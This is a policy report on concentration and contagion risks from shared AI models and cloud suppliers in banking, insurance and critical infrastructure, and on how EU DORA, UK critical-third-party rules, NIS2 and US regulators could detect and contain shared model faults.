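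Defending against attacks can also cause shared failures. If one patch in 1,000 causes an outage, a bank that installs 100 patches a month can expect an outage every ten months. If it installs 20 times as many, it can expect two a month. Banks that use the same supplier will often install the same faulty patch. The Bank expects patching to become much more frequent whether attackers or defenders gain the advantage. Even in its best scenario, banks may come to rely on a handful of AI developers to find and fix weaknesses.

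In a less favourable scenario, large banks defend themselves well but smaller suppliers don't. An attack on a supplier, or a supplier's decision to shut down as a precaution, then disrupts many banks at once. Failures in energy or telecoms could spread to finance in the same way.

The Bank of England's November *Financial Stability Report* (2026) gives cyber and operational risks even more prominence and concludes that advanced AI is tying firms more closely together through common technologies and providers. Business Quarter's *Bank warns over autonomous financial AI* (2026) reports the Bank's Financial Policy Committee's concern that agents could move deposits and investments so quickly that banks and regulators have less time to respond, even without an attack or fault and with every agent doing what its owner wants. For example, if a million savers each ask an agent to move their money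 whenever another bank looks safer, one rumour could start a run on a bank within minutes.

The committee considers that firms have so far made limited use of agents in systemically important functions. In the 2026 UK survey, 46 percent of firms that completed the full questionnaire had agents that could act within set restrictions, and 22 percent had agents with conditional autonomy. Firms may therefore be able to extend their use of agents quickly.

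### Observing, testing and containing the whole system

The Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority set up the AI Consortium to hear from banks, technology companies and academics. Separate groups of its members have worked on concentration and contagion. According to the Bank of England's minutes for October 2025, the concentration group identified five concerns: reliance on a few suppliers, disruption from model updates, shortages of computing capacity, a lack of minimum standards for suppliers, and a shortage of skilled people.

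The contagion group was concerned that if many firms use the same AI models to write software, their programs may become very similar and contain similar faults. These faults would remain after a firm stopped using the model. The group also expected similar models from different vendors to make correlated errors, which fits the tests of language models described earlier.

In February 2026, members working on new uses of AI suggested that failures could coincide even when the underlying models differ, according to the Bank of England's minutes. Their reason was that fast, autonomous systems may depend on the same infrastructure and be open to the same attacks.

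Supervisors' main question is usually whether each firm can use an AI system safely. By June the contagion group wanted to broaden it to include whether the wider financial system can observe, test and contain what AI systems do, according to the Bank of England. In practice, observing would require someone to know which firms use which model versions. Testing would mean giving several firms the same difficult cases and comparing their answers. Containing a failure would require a way to stop the faulty systems without stopping payments.

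Members advised against forecasting particular disasters and preferred war games, in which firms rehearse a failure together. They also wanted firms to report AI incidents in a standard form so that they could learn from each other's. These proposals are sensible responses to the problem, but they come from discussion, and the concentration group's evidence included a survey of its members' professional contacts, who may not be typical. The co-chairs promised a final publication later in 2026.

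The Bank of England has begun some of the testing. Parliament's Treasury Committee had accused it of a "wait and see" approach. Breeden (2026) rejected the accusation on the Bank's behalf in *Response to TSC inquiry report on AI in financial services*. Insurance Journal's *Bank of England Says It Is Testing AI Risks to Financial System* (2026) reports that the Bank is using scenarios and simulations, with a focus on herding. In Project Logos, it is working with the Bank for International Settlements on a simulated market in which language models manage portfolios. This work should provide better evidence about trading, but it won't show which real firms share a model.

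### Why insurers fear many claims from one cause

Insurers call it accumulation when one event leads to claims from many customers. They already plan for accumulation from earthquakes and floods, which they can limit by insuring buildings in different places. This may work less well for failures of an AI model, because customers who rely on the same model may be in different countries and industries.

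An insurer with 1,000 customers, each with a 1 percent chance of a £1 million claim in a year, expects to pay £10 million. If the claims are independent, it will pay more than £20 million in fewer than one year in 500. If one shared fault causes all the claims and occurs in one year in 100, the average is still £10 million, but in that year the insurer owes £1 billion. It must keep the other £990 million available or pay a reinsurer to do so. If that costs 5 percent of the sum each year, the insurer needs about £50 million on top of the £10 million for expected claims, so each customer's premium rises from £10,000 to about £60,000 before expenses.

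In November 2025, the Financial Times reported that the US insurers AIG, Great American and WR Berkley had asked regulators for permission to offer policies that exclude AI-related claims. Berkley's proposed exclusion applied to any actual or alleged use of AI, while AIG said it had no plans yet to use its exclusions. Verisk, which drafts standard policy wordings for US insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in general liability insurance from January 2026.

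Kevin Kalinich of the insurance broker Aon said the industry could afford a loss of $400 million or $500 million at one company, but not an AI provider's mistake that caused 1,000 or 10,000 losses at once. The insurer Mosaic said language models were too much of a black box to insure.

These moves show that insurers find the risk hard to price, but not that a large loss is likely. An insurer may refuse even a very unlikely risk if it could bankrupt the company. An exclusion also doesn't reduce the harm. A hospital without cover must itself pay for the consequences of a model's mistake, possibly in the same month as many other hospitals.

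### From a cloud outage to a faulty model

Lloyd's of London and the modelling firm AIR Worldwide estimated in *Cloud Down* (2018) that if one of the three largest cloud providers went offline in the United States for three to six days, total losses would be $6.9 billion to $14.7 billion. Insurers would pay about a fifth of that, or $1.5 billion to $2.8 billion. Businesses depend far more on cloud services now, so the same outage would probably cost more.

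No outage described in this report stopped a whole cloud provider for that long. The length of an outage matters to insurers because cyber policies often pay for lost business only after a waiting period of 8 to 12 hours. With a ten-hour wait, an insurer pays for five hours of a 15-hour outage and 62 hours of a three-day outage, which is about twelve times as many hours for an outage about five times as long.

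The CrowdStrike crash offers a rough real-world comparison. Parametrix, which insures against cloud outages, estimated that the crash cost the 500 largest American companies, excluding Microsoft, $5.4 billion, with insurance covering 10 to 20 percent. It put losses at almost $2 billion in health care and more than $1 billion in banking. These figures are also modelled, but they suggest that a multi-billion-dollar loss from one supplier's fault is realistic.

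For a scenario involving a faulty AI model, an insurer would have to estimate how often the model gives a harmful answer, how often staff miss it, and how long the fault goes unnoticed, rather than how long an outage lasts. For example, 500 hospitals might each use a drafting tool 20,000 times a year, with one use in 200,000 leading to a $1 million claim, for a total of 50 claims and $50 million a year. If one use in 20,000 led to a claim, the total would be $500 million a year, or $1 billion if the fault took two years to find. Nobody has good measurements of these rates in hospitals, so the result could easily be wrong by a factor of ten.

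The claims might also fall under several kinds of policy. A patient harmed by a wrong letter would sue for malpractice, while a bank's customer might claim for bad advice. Neither claim involves a cyberattack or an outage, so an insurer that looks for AI risk only in its cyber policies would underestimate its exposure.

In the first version of the example, each hospital would see one claim every ten years and have no reason to suspect the model. A company that insured all 500 would see 50 similar claims a year. Insurers could therefore detect some silent failures that no operator could, if they record the model and version in each claims file. If they exclude AI claims, they will lose much of this information.

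### Are the existing tools enough?

Sceptics can argue that regulators already know how to deal with faulty models, unreliable suppliers and herding. The FSB wrote in 2024 that existing rules address many of the weaknesses it had identified, though it thought more work might be needed. Some consortium members asked whether AI trading creates any risks that ordinary trading algorithms don't, and others replied that AI is less predictable and operates on a larger scale. The Global Risk Institute reported that several participants at an October 2025 workshop of Canadian regulators, companies and academics thought the greatest long-term danger might be innovating too slowly.

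This argument is strong for losses that banks can cover with capital, because capital absorbs a loss whatever its cause. UK banks hold a 2 percent countercyclical buffer, which is extra capital that the Bank of England can release in a crisis. In the ten-bank example, this would give each bank another £200 million, twice the unexpected loss, so none would have to cut its lending. If 4 percent of the loans went bad instead of 2, the unexpected loss would be £300 million and the buffer would run out.

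The argument is weaker when applied to finding a shared error before it causes losses. Banks usually validate a credit model by testing it on past loans. Ten banks could run that test correctly and all miss an error that matters only in conditions the past data don't include. A regulator's stress test of how banks would cope with a hypothetical recession can reveal the error only if someone estimates the losses without the shared model. Supervisors could do this with existing tools, but they would have to know which banks share a component.

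Existing rules also assume that people oversee what models do. Hedgeweek reports that Sarah Breeden, the Bank's deputy governor, has suggested this oversight may become hard to maintain as agents grow more autonomous, and that agents could need their own rules.

Some of the scenarios are speculative. Nobody has seen AI agents cause a bank run or shown that a shared AI model led many banks to misprice loans. The warnings about outages have more support, because shared suppliers have already failed and disrupted hospitals and banks. The uncertainty is a good reason to start with cheap measures, such as asking firms to name the model version in incident reports, which would be useful even if the worst scenarios never happen. Making every bank pay for an idle backup AI system would need much stronger evidence.

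Hospitals and utilities have less of this protection. No central bank adds up their risks, and the Bank of England looks at energy and telecoms mainly as services that finance depends on. Capital is also a poor substitute for a lost service. A bank can cover a bad loan with money it has set aside, but a hospital that loses its record system needs staff who can work without it that day.

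## EU and UK oversight of critical technology suppliers

Financial regulators have traditionally supervised banks, not the companies that banks buy from. If fifty banks rented computers from one cloud company, their regulator could examine all fifty contracts but had no power to question the supplier. EU and UK authorities now oversee a short list of suppliers directly.

The European Union's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) has applied since January 2025 to banks, insurers, payment companies, trading venues and most other financial firms. The EU adopted it in December 2022, two weeks after the launch of ChatGPT, and was mainly concerned with outages and cyberattacks. The UK regime is based on the Financial Services and Markets Act 2023. Both regimes are well suited to cloud failures, but it is much less clear how far they cover a model that keeps running while giving wrong answers.

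### What each bank must record and assess

DORA requires every firm to keep a register of its contracts for information and communications technology (ICT) services and mark those that support a critical or important function. An ICT service is any digital or data service supplied on an ongoing basis, so access to a hosted language model almost certainly counts. Firms report on their new contracts at least once a year, and the national authority can demand the full register.

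The registers cover all firms in a standard format, unlike a survey, which covers only those that answer. However, a bank that buys fraud-detection software contracts with the software vendor, not with the developer of the model inside the product. That contract must state whether the vendor may subcontract any service that supports a critical function, so the bank can ask whose model the product uses when negotiating it. DORA doesn't expressly require anyone to record the model's version.

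Before a firm signs a contract for a critical function, it must also assess concentration risk by considering whether the supplier would be hard to replace and whether the firm already has other critical contracts with that supplier or a closely connected one. It must then weigh the costs and benefits of alternatives, such as using several suppliers, and consider whether a long chain of subcontractors would stop it from monitoring the service.

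A bank that plans to run credit decisions, fraud checks and customer onboarding on one company's model should discover the problem through DORA's concentration risk assessment. The assessment can miss the risk if twenty banks each plan to use that model for fraud checks alone. Each has one critical contract with the supplier and a workable alternative, so all twenty can pass, and the banking system still ends up depending on one model. DORA's definition of concentration risk includes danger to the financial stability of the whole EU, but no bank can see enough of the market to judge that.

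### How the EU chooses its critical suppliers

The three European Supervisory Authorities, which cover banking, insurance and pensions, and securities markets, are responsible for identifying critical suppliers across firms. ESMA's *The European Supervisory Authorities designate critical ICT third-party providers* (2025) describes how they combined data from the firms' registers, assessed the suppliers with national authorities, and gave those they judged critical a chance to respond. Suppliers on the resulting list are called critical ICT third-party providers (CTPPs).

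DORA sets four criteria, and the authorities must consider them all:

- how badly a large-scale failure would affect financial services, given the number and total assets of the firms that use the supplier
- how many systemically important institutions rely on it, and how closely other firms depend on those institutions
- how far firms rely on it for critical functions, whether directly or through subcontractors
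- how hard it would be to replace

The reliance criterion is the most useful one for AI models because it includes indirect customers, whom surveys can easily miss. The authorities can identify those customers only if the registers cover the supply chain as far as the model provider.

The European Supervisory Authorities published their first list of critical technology suppliers on 18 November 2025, naming 19 companies. Morgan Lewis' *DORA* (2025) groups them into cloud companies, data centres, network providers and suppliers of specialist financial technology. The companies include Amazon Web Services, Google Cloud, Microsoft, IBM and Bloomberg, according to National Technology News' *AWS, Google, Microsoft and others considered ‘critical’ tech providers to financial sector*. PayTechLaw's *European Supervisory Authorities publish list of critical ICT third‑party providers* (2025) adds Oracle,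 SAP and Deutsche Telekom. Google and Microsoft develop AI models as well as renting out computing capacity, but neither OpenAI nor Anthropic is on the list.

That may change, since the authorities have to update the list every year. Seyfferth (2026) reported on 2 December, in *EU-Aufseher erwarten direkte Finanzaufsicht für KI-Firmen*, that European supervisors expect AI companies to come under direct oversight. A developer could also apply for designation itself, as DORA allows any supplier to do, and the authorities would have six months to decide.

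### What an EU overseer can do

One of the three European authorities acts as lead overseer for each supplier on the list. For example, the banking authority takes the role if banks hold most of the assets among a supplier's customers. The lead overseer can demand documents, question staff and inspect premises.

The overseer can also make recommendations, including on how the supplier rolls out patches and updates and on contract terms that might create a single point of failure. It could therefore recommend that a cloud company release new model versions in stages or keep the old version available for a few months, either of which would address a weakness exposed by past incidents.

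The overseer can impose a daily penalty on a supplier that withholds information, resists an inspection or fails to report on what it has done about a recommendation, but not on one that simply rejects a recommendation. The penalty is at most 1 percent of the supplier's average daily worldwide turnover and can run for up to six months. For a company with annual turnover of €73 billion, that is up to €2 million a day and about €365 million in total, or half a percent of a year's turnover. A supplier has 60 days to accept a recommendation or explain why it won't, and if the explanation is inadequate, the overseer names the supplier publicly.

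Banks must then take the unresolved risk into account. As a last resort, national authorities can order them to suspend their use of the service or end the contract.

An overseer also has less power outside the EU. It can inspect a site in a non-EU country only if the supplier consents and that country's authorities don't object. Otherwise it must rely on the documents it can obtain. Clancy and Pielichata (2026) reported doubts in *Risk managers question US reach of Dora third-party list* about how much control EU regulators would have over cloud providers, even though the list includes some EU subsidiaries. Overseeing an American developer that trains and tests its models in the US would be at least as difficult.

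DORA has already improved the evidence on outages. According to *Third parties cause third of ICT failures, Dora report shows* (Walker, 2026), outside suppliers caused about a third of the ICT failures in the first annual incident report. That figure doesn't measure how often one supplier's fault hit several firms at once.

### How the UK designates and oversees suppliers

In the UK, HM Treasury decides which suppliers are critical third parties (CTPs). Under the test it set out in 2024, it may designate a supplier only if it believes that failure or disruption of the supplier's services could threaten the stability of the financial system or confidence in it. It must consider how important the services are, and how many and what kinds of firms use them. It usually acts on a recommendation from the regulators and expects a decision to take about six months, including about three for the supplier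 to comment.

The Treasury designates companies as critical third parties, but the regulators oversee only the services that matter to the financial system. A designated cloud company's AI service can therefore fall outside this oversight if the regulators don't consider it important enough.

In the UK, the Bank of England, the Prudential Regulation Authority (the part of the Bank that supervises banks and insurers) and the Financial Conduct Authority share oversight of critical third parties (CTPs). Morrison Foerster lists six Fundamental Rules for CTPs. A CTP must act with integrity, use due skill, care and diligence, and act prudently. It must also have effective risk strategies and systems, control its affairs responsibly and effectively, and be open and cooperative with each regulator.

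More detailed rules cover governance, supply chains, cyber security, changes to systems, and incidents. The cloud companies must run resilience tests, assess themselves regularly and report major incidents, according to Tech Monitor. In a scenario test, a supplier checks whether it could keep its important services running through a severe but plausible failure, such as the loss of a whole region's data centres. A test could also cover a model that starts to misread payments, but the supplier would need a way to detect wrong answers before it could measure how fast it recovers.

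Morrison Foerster describes the UK law as broader in scope than DORA but more selective in its first designations. The regimes also differ in what regulators can require suppliers to do.

| | EU | UK |
|---|---|---|
| Suppliers covered | Technology suppliers | Any supplier to financial firms |
| Number designated | 19 in November 2025 | 4 in July 2026, rising to 9 in November |
| Main tool | Recommendations, which a supplier may decline with reasons | Binding rules |
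| Firms' supplier registers | Already in use | Yearly submission from 18 March 2027 |
| Strongest measure | Order firms to stop using the service | Ban the supplier from serving regulated firms |

The UK can compel a supplier more directly than the EU can, but until 2027 its regulators will know less about who uses which supplier. The FCA expects the new registers to help it identify more suppliers to designate.

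### Parliament's call to designate AI providers

The UK rules took effect in January 2025, but they bind a supplier only after the Treasury designates it, and the Treasury designated none for the first eighteen months. In January 2026 the House of Commons Treasury Committee recommended that the Treasury designate the major AI and cloud providers by the end of the year, and asked why it had been so slow.

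In April, Breeden replied for the Bank of England that an AI provider could be designated if the failure or disruption of its services threatened financial stability. She didn't commit to designating any particular company. The Treasury replied that it expected to make its first decisions by the end of 2026, according to HSF Kramer (2026).

The UK Treasury's first designations of critical third parties took effect on 13 July and covered Amazon Web Services, Google Cloud, Microsoft and Oracle (UK government, *UK financial system strengthened with new safeguards for major technology providers*). All four companies publicly supported the aims of the regime or promised to comply, though Google made its optimism conditional on "effective implementation and meaningful industry engagement". On 17 November the Treasury added five more suppliers, including BlackRock and Bloomberg (Wraight, 2026, *Treasury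 designates BlackRock, Bloomberg and three more firms as critical third parties*). These two supply investment services and financial data, not foundation models.

The committee got most of what it had asked for on cloud services. Its chair, Meg Hillier, welcomed the July decision and said the government might one day need to consider designating specific AI firms. Lewis Silkin (2026) reports that the committee wants this watched closely so that the failure of a major provider doesn't catch the UK unprepared.

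### One wrong answer at twenty banks

Suppose ten banks in the EU and ten in the UK screen payments with the same model, which they access through a designated cloud company. After an update, the model starts treating one kind of fraudulent transfer as normal. Its speed and the quality of its other answers don't change.

Banks have the first duty to detect problems. DORA requires them to set up early warning indicators and find the root causes of incidents. In the Treasury Committee's *Oral evidence* (2025), David Geale, an executive director of the UK's FCA, said the regulator expects firms to test whether their products deliver the right outcomes. He didn't expect his supervisors to examine individual models, because "they are not coders", and he doubted that they could spot a rogue piece of data themselves. They would instead look at complaints, ombudsman cases and trends.

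That approach works when a fault does visible harm at one bank, but in this case no single bank's figures look unusual.

Even a bank that notices its model is missing fraud may not have to report it. DORA defines an incident as an unplanned event that compromises the security of a firm's systems and also harms its data or services. Missed fraud plainly harms the service, but it may not compromise security. If a misconfigured server corrupts the model's output, as happened to Claude in August 2025, a bank could reasonably argue that the system had lost its integrity. If the flaw came from training, the system is running exactly as its developer released it, and a lawyer could argue that no incident has occurred. A bank can't tell from the outside which of these caused the problem.

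Banks must record every incident but report only major ones, based on criteria such as the number of clients affected, the duration and the cost. If a bank had to report only incidents that cost it more than €100,000, and each of the ten EU banks lost €60,000, they would lose €600,000 in total without any of them having to report it. The reporting rule therefore has the same weakness as separate deployment assessments, because it measures harm one firm at a time.

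If two or three banks crossed the reporting threshold, DORA would work much better. Each would send its national authority a first notice and, once it had found the root cause, a final report. The national authority passes the details to the European authorities, which decide whether other countries need to know. If two banks named the same model in their final reports, that would probably be enough to start an investigation. This is the most promising way to discover a shared fault under either regime, but it depends on banks tracing their losses to the model and naming it.

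An EU overseer also checks whether the cloud company monitors material incidents and promptly reports them to customers. UK regulators require open and timely communication from critical third parties, according to the FCA's *UK financial regulators to begin overseeing Critical Third Parties announced by Treasury* (2026). These companies must also tell the regulators anything the regulators would reasonably expect to be told, according to the UK government's *Financial Services AI Adoption Plan* (2026). That duty is broad enough to cover wrong answers, but the cloud company can only report those it knows about. It can see that requests succeed, but it usually can't tell which transfers later turned out to be fraudulent.

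The cloud company's responsibility also depends on the contract. If it sells the model as its own service, the model's performance is part of what it supplies. If the banks buy from the developer and the model only runs on the cloud company's machines, the cloud company can truthfully say that the machines worked. The developer is the most likely to learn of the problem, because it receives complaints from different customers, but neither regime requires it to tell financial regulators unless they have designated it.

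Once somebody has found the fault, the banks have to act first, because both regimes leave them fully responsible for the services they buy. DORA requires an exit strategy for each critical function, and the strategy must cover a decline in service quality as well as an outage. A bank that has followed this rule properly would have a tested alternative.

The authorities would be slower, because DORA gives the lead overseer three months after an inspection to make recommendations and the supplier 60 days to respond. A national authority that finds a bank's response inadequate must then warn the bank of a possible suspension, and has up to 60 days to decide. If everyone used the full time allowed, about seven months could pass between the inspection and an order to stop using the model. UK regulators could impose conditions on the supplier directly, which should be faster. An EU authority could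 order only a partial suspension to avoid causing a shared outage. Banks would then stop using the model to clear payments automatically, but staff could keep using it for less important work.

### Does operational resilience include correct answers?

DORA addresses service quality more directly outside its reporting rules. It defines digital operational resilience as supporting the continued provision of financial services "and their quality", and it requires lead overseers to assess the quality of a supplier's services along with their security and availability. Contracts for critical functions must contain precise quantitative and qualitative performance targets. An overseer could therefore ask a cloud company how it checks that a model's answers haven't got worse, and a bank could write a maximum error rate into its contract.

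UK oversight of suppliers is weaker. The regulators say they oversee only the resilience of suppliers' services, and the statutory test refers to failure or disruption. A payment-screening service that approves fraud has arguably failed, but most of the rules are easier to apply to a service that has stopped. The UK regulates the quality of output mainly through the banks. The Bank of England has had principles since 2023 for how banks should manage the risk of faulty models, and the FCA holds named senior managers accountable for the results.

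EU and UK law both offer some basis for questioning a supplier about wrong answers, though the basis is clearer in the EU. Neither regime gives anyone the specific task of comparing errors across banks that use the same model.

### Should regulators designate model developers?

The case for designation is strongest where a developer sells directly to financial firms. Overseeing Amazon or Microsoft doesn't help a bank that gets its model directly from the developer, and only the developer can fix a flaw in the model itself. A designated developer would have to communicate with regulators and customers during an incident, and its regulators could ask which firms use which version.

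Official support for direct oversight of AI providers is growing. The government's AI adoption plan recommends that the Treasury and regulators assess them for designation. It describes several large AI and cloud providers as increasingly critical to financial firms but outside direct oversight. That description was already out of date for cloud companies when the plan was published on 14 July 2026, because the first four designations had taken effect the day before, but it still held for independent AI developers. HSF Kramer also cite the Mills Review, an independent report for the FCA on AI in retail finance, which forecasts that much of the critical infrastructure of financial services will run on AI by 2030.

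The main argument against designating developers now is that they may not yet meet the test. Breeden reported in her letter that financial firms had not adopted generative AI or agents in ways that would pose systemic risk, but warned that the risks could increase rapidly. The Treasury intends to designate "only a small number" of suppliers.

Designation could also make banks check a supplier less carefully. They might treat it as an endorsement, even though the Treasury has tried to prevent this by stating that designation "does not imply any judgement on the quality, security or reliability" of a service. In the EU, financial firms may use a designated supplier from outside the EU only if it sets up an EU subsidiary within 12 months. If a developer refused, every bank there would have to drop the developer's model by the same deadline, so a rule meant to reduce shared risk would make them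 all lose access. A developer that already has an EU company could easily avoid this.

Some models would fall outside oversight either way. A bank that downloads an open-weight model and runs it on its own machines receives no ongoing service from the developer, so the developer probably isn't a supplier under DORA. If fifty banks downloaded the same flawed file, each would be responsible for its own copy, with no overseer responsible for the flaw they share.

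The EU's AI Act fills part of the gap by requiring developers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents to the European Commission. These include deaths, serious harm to property and lasting disruption of critical infrastructure. A slow rise in missed fraud would probably not qualify.

The case for designating model developers as critical suppliers is stronger for outages than for wrong answers. Existing rules cover outages, so regulators would only have to apply them to another kind of company. Designation would do little about wrong answers unless regulators also required developers to report any drop in quality, with the model version and dates, to every operator it might have affected.

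The adoption plan's two voluntary proposals could help sooner. One is a shared, anonymous record of AI incidents and near misses across UK finance. If it included model versions, it could help link twenty small errors that no bank had to report. The other would have independent assessors check an AI supplier once on behalf of many firms. That would save effort and probably make the average check more thorough, but every bank that relied on the certificate would be exposed to any flaw the assessor missed.

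### Hospitals, energy and water

Hospitals and utilities have no equivalent of DORA's lead overseers. Their main EU cyber security rules come from the NIS2 directive, which covers energy, health care, drinking water and other essential sectors. Member states had until October 2024 to put it into national law, and many missed the deadline. Operators must manage security risks, including those from their suppliers. After a significant incident, they must send an early warning within 24 hours, a fuller notice within 72 hours and a final report within about a month.

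NIS2 also regulates cloud companies directly, but it has no separate category for AI developers. Like DORA, it deals with the security of networks and information systems, so it is similarly unclear whether it covers a model that runs normally but gives wrong answers. A hospital would know to report a ransomware attack, but it might not think to report a drafting tool that had started leaving drug allergies out of its summaries.

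Under DORA, banks' national authorities pass details of major incidents to the authorities or incident-response teams that work under NIS2. These bodies also receive reports from hospitals and utilities, so they are better placed than any financial regulator to notice that a bank and a hospital have had trouble with the same model. They can notice this only if both reports name the model.

A lead overseer must also try to limit disruption to a supplier's customers outside finance, and the supplier can present evidence of how a recommendation would affect them. If an overseer wanted a faulty model taken offline, the cloud company could point out that hospitals were using it to sort urgent messages. Hospitals would also benefit if an overseer got a cloud company to repair a shared service, although they have no part in deciding what the overseer examines.

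In the UK, regulations from 2018 set security duties for energy, water, health and other essential services. In November 2025 the government introduced the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill to extend them. As introduced, the bill would cover data centres and companies that manage other organisations' IT, speed up incident reporting, and let regulators designate suppliers that are critical to essential services. The power to designate suppliers is the closest to the CTP regime for finance. A regulator might use it for a company that supplies patient-record software to most hospitals in a region, and could then ask which model the software depends on. Each sector would still have its own regulator, so somebody would have to combine the regulators' findings.

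### The United States

The United States has no list of critical suppliers like those in the EU and UK. The Bank Service Company Act of 1962 lets federal banking agencies examine certain services that outside companies perform for banks, but the agencies mostly approach AI through the banks themselves.

Three top US regulators, including the Federal Reserve, have been questioning banks about advanced AI, according to *Banking Watchdogs Ramp Up AI Scrutiny as Stability Fears Mount, Sources Say* (Anand, Seers and Reggiori Wilkes, October 2026). They asked whether banks use technology developed in China, use AI agents for cyber defence, and can control increasingly autonomous systems. A regulator would learn a good deal about each bank from its answers, and could identify a common supplier by comparing the answers of several banks.

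US federal banking agencies placed AI agents outside their guidance in 2026, according to *AGs warn Congress that AI threatens the financial system* (Pape, 2026). On 24 September, a bipartisan coalition of 26 state attorneys general asked congressional leaders to regulate the AI industry immediately. *Attorney General Ellison calls on Congress to protect Americans from unchecked AI* (Minnesota Attorney General's Office, 2026) reports that they described unchecked AI development as a potential threat to the financial system, critical infrastructure and national security. They also want states to keep their own AI laws and be able to enforce federal ones. Because their appeal concerns the whole industry, it could lead to duties for developers that apply whether the customer is a bank, a hospital or a water company.

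Patrick Harker, a former president of the Federal Reserve Bank of Philadelphia, sees less need to wait. In *Bank examiners already have a good template for regulating AI*, Harker (2026) argues that the recent federal guidance stopped short of setting rules for banks' use of AI, but that examiners already have some tools for checking that these systems operate safely. This is persuasive for a single bank, because an examiner doesn't need a new law to ask how the bank tests a model, who reviews its answers and what happens when it fails, but less so for a fault that twenty banks share. Examiners could find all twenty banks well run, and the agencies would discover the fault only if they had asked every bank for its model version and error records in the same form and compared the answers.
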